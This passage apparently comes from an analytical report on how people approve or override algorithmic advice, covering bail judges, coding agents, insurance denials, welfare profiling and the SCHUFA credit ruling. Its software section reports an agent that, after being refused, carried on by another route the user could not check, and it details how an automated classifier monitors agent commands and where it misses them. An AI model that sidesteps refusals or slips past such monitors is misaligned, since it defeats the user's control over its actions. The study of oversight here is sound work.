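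The trial covered one county, and these are interim data. The judge also had information beyond the score and the factors behind it, so the PSA may have added little. Some of the same researchers have since run another randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, this time also recording all the information available to the judges. *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to develop a tool that compares the likely results of each decision instead of predicting misconduct alone. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of missing court on release and a 10% chance with cash bail, while another has a 40% chance on release and 38% with cash bail. An ordinary risk score ranks the second defendant as riskier to release, but bail reduces the first defendant's risk more.

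### Judges whose overrides help, and judges whose overrides don't

The Dane County judge did better than the tool she overrode, but most of the bail judges studied by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang did not. The economists tested whether each judge's overrides led to less misconduct than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

The economists faced the same gap in the evidence, since detained people have no chance to misbehave. To fill it, they relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. If two judges receive similar defendants and one releases far more of them, the lenient judge's cases provide some evidence of how the people the strict judge detained would have behaved. The economists used this pattern across many judges to estimate how the defendants as a group would have behaved if released. They then compared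 each judge with the algorithm when it released the same share of defendants.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but they seemed to make better use of facts the algorithm lacked and to react less to vivid recent events.

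These results are consistent with the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Angelova and her colleagues compared judge and algorithm at equal release rates, which tests who is better at choosing the people to release. In the Dane County comparison, the tool also scored worse for recommending cash bail more often. An algorithm that ranks people well can still give poor advice if its cut-off is badly set, and a judge who corrects for the cut-off can do well even if her ranking is no better. The trial also covered only one county, which may have had one of the good judges.

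A high override rate shows only that judges hold real authority. In Harris County, where judges departed from many release recommendations, the federal courts held that the bail system was unconstitutional because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice. Albright cites an earlier estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that a predictive algorithm making the bail decisions itself could have cut jail populations by 42% with no increase in crime.

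### Unequal refusals in Kentucky

An earlier version of Albright's study found that before Kentucky's law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to be released without money bail. Afterwards the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, although the recommendation was the same for both.

Even if judges had followed every recommendation, the racial gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

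Albright found that little of the racial difference came from judges overriding the recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties, and those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, regardless of the defendant's race. For every 10 additional points in the Black share of a judge's cases, the judge's response was about 4 points weaker. When the analysis allowed each judge to respond differently, three-quarters of the racial difference disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had found a similar pattern between regions.

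An auditor who examined each judge separately could therefore have found almost nothing wrong while the state as a whole became less equal. Training judges to treat their own defendants alike would also do little if the inequality came from judges in Louisville and rural counties adopting the same policy to different degrees.

### Why authority stayed with the judges

A judge in Kentucky could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the court officer on the phone, so the burden of a refusal, which the credit officer called R, was apparently very small. But none of these studies made overriding harder for some judges than for others, so it is a conjecture that judges kept their authority because refusing was easy.

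The form of the advice probably matters too. A judge who hears "moderate risk" still has to decide and work out her reasons, while a drafted ruling supplies both and may anchor her. Albright's results partly support this, because judges who already knew the risk level changed their decisions when a recommendation accompanied it. No one has tested whether a drafted ruling would have moved them further.

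Lawyers may also help to explain why judges in Virginia depart from risk scores at sentencing. Defence lawyers have good reason to attack high scores, and prosecutors to attack low ones, so the judge hears the case against the proposal, which the analysts in the coin-flip trial rarely did. But lawyers can't explain the departures in Kentucky, where the judge set initial bail within a few minutes, after a phone call with a court officer, and still overrode most recommendations for leniency.

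There is better evidence that blame matters. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can prove she was wrong to set bail that a person can't pay. McKay describes a man in Fayette County, Kentucky, who spent 83 days in jail because he could not post $7,500, and nobody can know whether he would have come to court if he had been released without bail. Kentucky elects its judges, so a visible mistake is more dangerous for them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, which is hard to explain by the facts of the cases they decided next.

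In the Dane County trial, 70% of the judge's departures from the score she had seen were towards leniency. Fear of blame would explain why judges reject advice to release people, but it doesn't explain these departures. The judge's other information about the person may explain them better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who has investigated for herself doesn't need to defer, and a judge at a bail hearing usually knows something about the case that isn't in the score. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying what judges know.

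In Kentucky and Virginia, the scores' effect on judges' decisions faded over time, which is the reverse of authority drift. The credit officer lets her checks lapse because she never learns when they would have helped. Judges had their own way of deciding before the scores were introduced, and perhaps went back to it once attention to the new policy had passed. This is also a guess. If it is right, the effect should not fade in the same way among judges who have never worked without a score.

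Officials in the justice system do sometimes follow a tool's recommendations. Albright cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, in which release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the removal may not account for the whole fall.

### What a small average effect can hide

An average effect near zero can mean that a score had no effect or that it moved decisions about different people in opposite directions. The second happened in both Dane County and Virginia. In Virginia, some people with high scores served longer sentences because of the tool, but a legislator looking only at the prison population would have concluded that judges ignored it.

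The effect of risk scores can also fall mainly on one group. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025) examines a large Texas county that introduced scores. An earlier draft estimated that the scores increased release without money bail by between 4.5% and 7.5%, and that low-income defendants accounted for the increase. The type of bail matters most to them, since others can often pay.

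In Kentucky, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points at every score it covered. The relative increase was largest near the cut-off, which partly supports the expectation that proposals have most influence in close cases. The rate rose by a quarter at a score of 0, from a base of 60%, and by well over half at a score of 13, from a base of 18%. Two people one point apart on either side of the cut-off therefore had quite different prospects, despite having almost the same predicted risk.

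None of this shows how judges respond when a proposal is wrong. Albright describes an older study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that comes close. They examined cases in which someone had miscalculated the range that sentencing guidelines recommend based on the facts. The judges had the facts needed to find the error and full discretion to depart from the range, but on average, a recommendation that was too high or too low still moved the sentence in the same direction by part of the error.

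Trials can also produce a wrong estimate of the average effect. A judge who sees scores in half her cases may learn what the tool weighs most heavily and apply that in the other half, which would make the score look less influential than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges with different habits and shows how a trial's design can change the estimated effect.

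### From scores with warnings to drafted rulings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known ruling on these tools, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner kept its workings secret. Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process because he could not challenge how the company had computed it. The court upheld his sentence but required reports containing such scores to carry written warnings, including that the method was secret and that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

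The ruling relies on the judge knowing how much the score influenced her. The analysts in the coin-flip trial seldom mentioned the agent whose arguments they had adopted, and a judge may be just as unaware of a score's influence when she says it merely confirmed her view. A warning that the tool can be wrong also doesn't help her recognise when it is.

Generative AI can give judges a draft ruling that already includes the reasons. In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley released letters from two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, who had each withdrawn an order containing serious errors. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, another AI service. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review.

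## Software: approving code and commands written by AI

Programmers approve AI drafts far more often than judges do, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Their tools record many of these decisions. Those records and one large experiment suggest that programmers keep considerable control over an agent's plans and finished code, but very little over the individual commands it runs.

### Plans, commands and finished changes

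Suppose a programmer at the bank asks a coding agent to fix an error on the page where customers apply for loans. The agent may first propose a plan. While it works, it asks permission to run commands, for example to install a package or delete a folder. At the end, the agent or the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Colleagues can comment on it before someone accepts it.

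| What needs approval | What the approver sees | What refusing involves |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | A description of what the agent intends to do | Writing a sentence or two of correction before the work starts |
| A command | Often a single line of code | Holding up the task while the agent waits or tries another way |
| A pull request | The changed lines, a description and often test results | Explaining the problem, then revising or abandoning finished work |

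Commands are the hardest of these to judge from the screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval screens of many agent systems. Plans and previews of changed lines gave approvers the most information, while most prompts showed only a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. The prompt doesn't show the script's contents, so reading the prompt more carefully would not help.

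Refusing a command may not stop an AI agent from doing the same thing another way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether this approach complied with the earlier refusals.

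### What Claude Code users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company published these figures in August to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. And a user may reject a plan they mostly like just to get a revised version. Still, people who send back two plans in five are clearly influencing what the agent does. A plan is easier to understand and correct than a command, and it probably gives the user more to disagree with. We can't tell from the figures how much each of these differences contributes to the gap in approval rates.

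Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users had given almost unlimited permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

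The 97% therefore describes only the commands that still produced a prompt. Nobody approved or refused the rest one by one.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the approval rate at 93%. The two figures don't establish that refusals fell from 7% to 3% in five months, because Anthropic gives neither a sample nor a period for either figure, and the mix of prompts was changing. When users write rules for routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier, which would tend to lower the approval rate. Better agents would raise it.

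### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic also tested directly whether people would stop a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but approving the command did not run it.

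The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%).

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked.

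Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. That fits research on vigilance and rare targets. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, people who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to see the command late in the session, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

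The testers had no stake in the code, and a programmer whose own company's database was at risk might have looked harder. But the testers knew about the evaluation, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a product change to justify, and it compared its check with people clicking through prompts, not with people reviewing each command thoroughly. In March it had written that the check was arguably a step backwards for users who review every action carefully.

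The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March tests included harmless actions too. In a sample of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted. Those cases were probably harder than the "clearly dangerous" commands in the experiment. Anthropic also chose some of them because an employee had refused them, so they don't allow a fair comparison with people.

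Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have been riskier from the start.

None of these weaknesses seems large enough to explain a gap between 13.6% and 89%. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people can do much better under other conditions. In its experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules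 in advance.

The group with rules stopped about 40% of the unwanted actions. People who approved each action stopped about 60%, and the automated reviewer stopped about 55%, so human approval did at least roughly as well as automation. These participants judged only 18 actions, more than a third of them unwanted, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study saw one bad command among many harmless ones.

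The rules did badly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when prompted. Many Claude Code users have instead written rules so broad that the agent rarely needs their approval.

Programmers may not realise how little they check. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some respondents may really be careful, since they weren't the people in Anthropic's experiment, but the testers' results are a reason to doubt such self-reports. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, some of which may reflect only tiredness or a deadline.

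### Do reviewers still check finished code?

Reviewers refuse finished changes far more often than commands. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests by coding agents in popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Projects merged 6,774 of them, or 61%. The data come from *AIDev* (2026), a collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests used in much of the research in this area. The part researchers use most ends in July 2025, so these results describe older agents.

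A merged pull request hasn't necessarily had an independent review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from the same collection and found that only 39.7% received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. But several agents submit work through the account of the developer who launched them, and that developer may have read the code closely first.

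Whether human review is becoming more or less common depends partly on what counts as review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged agent-written pull requests several times faster than human-written ones, with less discussion. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written code, but the developer who launched the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code; otherwise it gets less. The developer knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but a colleague is more likely to notice what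 the developer overlooked.

Results also differ between agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from the agent Devin drew the most comments and those from OpenAI's Codex the fewest. Overall, it found more comments on agents' work than on people's, contrary to the Carnegie Mellon study by Agarwal and Miller's team. Different mixes of agents could explain part of the disagreement.

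Changes in how the same person reviews an agent's work as they see more of it are more relevant to authority drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code over seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. These rates are low partly because many reviews contain only comments, with no approval or rejection. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last.

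Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, and the agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, so neither general leniency nor smaller changes explain the rise. The researchers think reviewers most likely approved more out of habit as their workload grew. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog more than closer reading. But the researchers had no measure of code quality, and if the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more and had less to comment on.

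*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no decline in how specific or useful the wording of the comments was. This makes simple carelessness a somewhat less likely explanation. Reviewers seem to have written fewer comments of about the same quality. They may have found fewer faults or looked at less of the code, and wording alone can't show which.

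This gradual rise in approvals is compatible with the Carnegie Mellon finding that fewer changes went unreviewed. A project may start requiring a review of every change while its regular reviewers begin to approve changes more readily.

### Faults that appear after merging

If reviewers were approving much worse code from agents, more problems should show up later, but the evidence is mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent-written pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human-written ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and tracked whether developers reversed them. Developers reversed changes by Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often. The rates for the three other agents didn't differ clearly from the human rate.

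*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company with a "2x" mandate, found no clear increase in bug fixes after AI-labelled pull requests once the researchers accounted for how busy the developers were. Before that adjustment, developers followed these pull requests with more bug fixes, but also with more new features.

These studies count only the faults that someone noticed and dealt with. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automated tool to inspect 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and concluded that a successful merge was not a reliable sign of good code. The new problems it found were mostly poor structure that makes code harder to maintain. A smaller number were bugs, which were often serious.

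As with the credit officer, low fault rates don't show that anyone is still checking. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that information available at merging barely distinguished changes that would need a fix from those that wouldn't, so a project can't easily use it to decide which changes to read closely.

### When an AI reviews the code first

Many teams now have an AI comment on a code change before a person reviews it, so the reviewer sees the AI's suggestions about where the faults are as well as the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reported an early experiment showing how this can narrow a reviewer's search.

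Researchers planted faults in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch. For the others, they started with either a review by ChatGPT or a review that listed every planted fault, which the researchers presented as an AI's work.

On average, developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT reported. They concentrated on the lines it pointed to, while people working alone commented on a wider variety of lines. In the typical review, developers found half of the planted faults, with or without ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's own reviews contained 42% of these faults on average, so its users added very few. They did report more minor problems than people working alone. Even a perfect list of the faults saved no time, because developers still checked each item against the code.

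Like the radiologists in the British mammography study, the developers seem to have treated the unmarked parts of the code as safer than they were. Tufano and colleagues suggest a form of decide-first review, in which reviewers see the AI's comments only after submitting their own.

The 2024 ChatGPT model was much weaker than today's tools, and a better tool leaves fewer faults unmarked. Reviewers who focus on the marked places could therefore miss fewer faults, but they could also pay even less attention to the rest of the code. The experiment with the perfect list doesn't resolve this because the list left no planted faults unmarked.

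Later studies focus more on usefulness than on attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of an AI reviewer's comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close. An eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), tested a different kind of pointer by labelling some passages of code as AI-written. Salerno and colleagues report that developers looked at the labelled passages for longer but didn't review them more thoroughly overall. The time developers spend on a passage is therefore a poor measure of the share of errors they catch.

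### From approving to interrupting

People approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience with coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

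Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve actions beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which is real supervision. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

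The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, remarking that experienced users gave the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. That objection has some force because the interruption rates are measured per turn, and they could rise per turn while falling per action. For example, if a new user's turns contain ten actions and an experienced user's contain 30, then at the reported rates the new user would interrupt once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 333.

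Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approved every action partly because that was the default. People who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the beginning. The data also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, so we can't tell whether they were monitoring the AI or just occasionally annoyed by it.

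The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that each reading is true of some people. Of the respondents, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents and 52% said they checked the result at the end, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of the code and shipped it once it passed a test.

Users probably give up little real authority when they stop approving each command, since the testers rarely used theirs. They may even gain some if they turn the attention they save to the plan and the result. But watching the agent works only for mistakes the user can still undo, such as a bad edit to a file. Interrupting the agent after it has deleted a customer database is too late.

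### A second AI with the right to refuse

Claude Code's automated check acts before a command runs. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. By 12 November, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

This changed formal authority as well as real authority. The old default required the user's consent before most risky actions. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, states that "a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of you". The classifier can allow a command that the user never sees, or block one that she would have approved. She can still interrupt the agent, write her own rules or return to manual approval, so she keeps the right to choose who approves actions, unless her employer has fixed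 the setting.

In the version Anthropic described in March, the agent could read files and edit them within the project without a check. For most other actions, a quick filter flagged anything suspicious, and the classifier then reasoned about it more carefully. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Human approvers have no such protection, and in the coin-flip trial they often adopted the agent's arguments as their own.

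Anthropic wrote the classifier's basic instructions and more than twenty default rules about what to block, though users can change some of them. Part of the users' authority has therefore passed to the company that also makes the agent. This is closer to open delegation than to drift because Anthropic announced the change and described the new safeguard, although users who accepted the default may never have considered the change.

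The user still has one advantage over the classifier, because she knows what she wants. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history. The paid testers lacked this knowledge because the project wasn't theirs, so their failure to catch what the classifier missed doesn't show that a project's owner would fail too.

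The system returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. These prompts should be rarer than the old ones and more often worth reading, but Anthropic doesn't report how well people judge them. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't work. He also notes that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

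When people approve fewer commands, they have more finished work to review. Anthropic reports that users of the automated check at its team and enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests, though those who adopted it may have been more productive anyway. At Nuro, one of those customers, research agents work overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning.

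## Insurance, credit and welfare: bulk approval and the legal test

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, rejected claims without opening the patient's file, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her one working week at the average speed.

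### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Cigna's system, PXDX, checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which the company considers a given test or procedure acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, it marks the claim for denial. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the marked claims went to Cigna's medical directors, who signed them in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. These doctors had the training to judge whether a patient needed a test, but they saw no patient records, so they could not make that judgment.

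Bulk signing also made new denials worthwhile. Denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor reading it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its officials estimated that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying without review, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Paying a doctor to read each file would have used up that saving. The duty to review had protected patients by making small denials too expensive, and bulk signing removed that protection even though doctors still signed the denials.

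Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to answer detailed questions. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so Cigna was denying payment rather than care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

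He may be right about many of them. The documents show how many claims the doctors denied and how fast, but not how many denials were wrong. A well-made list could be right most of the time, but the signatures would not make it more accurate.

Appeals could reveal some of the errors, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and overturned the decision.

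ProPublica's later report on a congressional inquiry gives figures for another kind of denial, Cigna's refusals to authorise treatment in advance under its Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five of these, and about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so 80% is not the error rate for all denials. But even if PXDX appeals succeeded that often, with 5% of patients appealing, Cigna would reverse only 4% of these denials and learn almost nothing about the rest.

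American courts have begun to ask whether a doctor really made the decision to deny coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed contract claims against UnitedHealth to proceed. The patients allege that an algorithm cut off payment for their care after they left the hospital, although their policies promised that clinicians would decide. The next month a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PXDX go ahead. Neither ruling settled whether the insurer had done wrong.

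The rules have also become more specific. Federal guidance from 2024 lets Medicare Advantage insurers use algorithms as long as they base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only licensed professionals to refuse care as medically unnecessary and requires them to consider the patient's clinical history. The clinical history requirement matters more, because a licensed doctor had already signed every PXDX denial.

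### Clerks who met the person and still agreed

Approvers in Polish job centres, unlike Cigna's doctors, spoke with the person concerned. Between 2014 and 2019 these centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the system put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

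Clerks had the right to change a profile, but the research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that clerks questioned fewer than one in 100. Their reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Clerks who are short of time or afraid of their supervisors will leave a wrong profile unchanged as readily as a right one.

The interview was also a weak source of evidence. HIIG notes that one question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, offered 22 preset answers. If a man explained that he looked after his mother and that the only bus to town had stopped running, the clerk would have had to pick one answer, and the system would have scored only that. The interview could have given the clerk grounds to disagree with the profile, but it was used to produce the profile instead.

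The people she profiled couldn't easily correct her either. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that gathered statistics from 100 labour offices, called for a right to appeal against the profile. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set the rules for profiling in a statute instead of a ministerial regulation. The government abandoned the system the following year.

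### Call workers who resisted faulty scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped much better with a faulty model. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20 that the model computed from county records. If the score for the risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

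A technical fault fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so the score on the screen was sometimes too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with what the workers had done.

The workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% when the true score was higher and around 30% otherwise. The investigators who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those with a higher true score and for 15% of the others, so the workers' suspicions were mostly sound.

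They had taken some account of the tool. Of the cases that the recalculated scores put in the mandatory group, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

The gap between 66% and 57% is modest, however, and the 57% is not a failure rate. Many of the displayed scores were only slightly wrong, and a family just below the cut-off may well have needed a visit. The recalculated score can also be wrong, since it is only the model's prediction from the right inputs. Below the top of the scale, workers investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones.

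De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success, though they couldn't test them separately. The workers had heard the call, which the model did not use. They could look up the county's records and find the correct entry where the model had received a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. It is unclear whether workers hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well.

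The tool also showed only a number, without reasons. Listing its inputs might have exposed the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues think it might equally have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records. Cigna's doctors had no file to compare with the proposal, and Polish clerks had the person in front of them but little time or encouragement to disagree. Allegheny's workers had independent evidence and used it, even though they had to ask a supervisor to override a mandatory mark.

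### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The word "solely" seems at first to let an organization avoid the rule by having someone sign each decision. A law that required only a human signature would treat all three workplaces alike.

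The leading case began when a lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. The agency described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), where it went through the three conditions of Article 22.

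| Condition | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes. The term is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. |
| Does it rest solely on automated processing? | Yes. SCHUFA computes the score automatically from personal data. |
| Does it seriously affect the person? | Yes. Lenders draw strongly on the score, and a low one leads to refusal in almost all cases. |

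Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision, provided that it played a determining role in whether the person got credit.

The Court supported this reading by describing the consequences of the narrower one. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The applicant could not get the explanation she was entitled to. Under the Court's reading, Article 22 forbids such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the result.

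The Court thus attached legal duties to real authority, even though the lender kept formal authority. It didn't need to ask how carefully the lender's staff had worked, because it found that the automated decision came one step before they became involved.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because the German court had found that a low score nearly always led to refusal. The result could be different if a lender gave the same score little weight.

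### How later cases applied the test

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a split between lower and higher German courts over how to prove that a score played a determining role. In its April 2025 ruling, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a lender who pays for SCHUFA's scores relies on them heavily, unless SCHUFA can show otherwise. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich have instead required claimants to show that the score determined the refusal in their own case. This is hard for rejected applicants to show because they cannot see what the lender would have done with a better score.

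The woman's case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in November 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that she had applied for a €5,000 loan and had no record of missed payments. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the lender, TeamBank, treated as a sign of high risk. TeamBank argued that it also considered income and debts. The court held that Article 22 applied anyway, because TeamBank consulted the score for every application and used a version of it built for that loan. A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when the lender also considers other factors.

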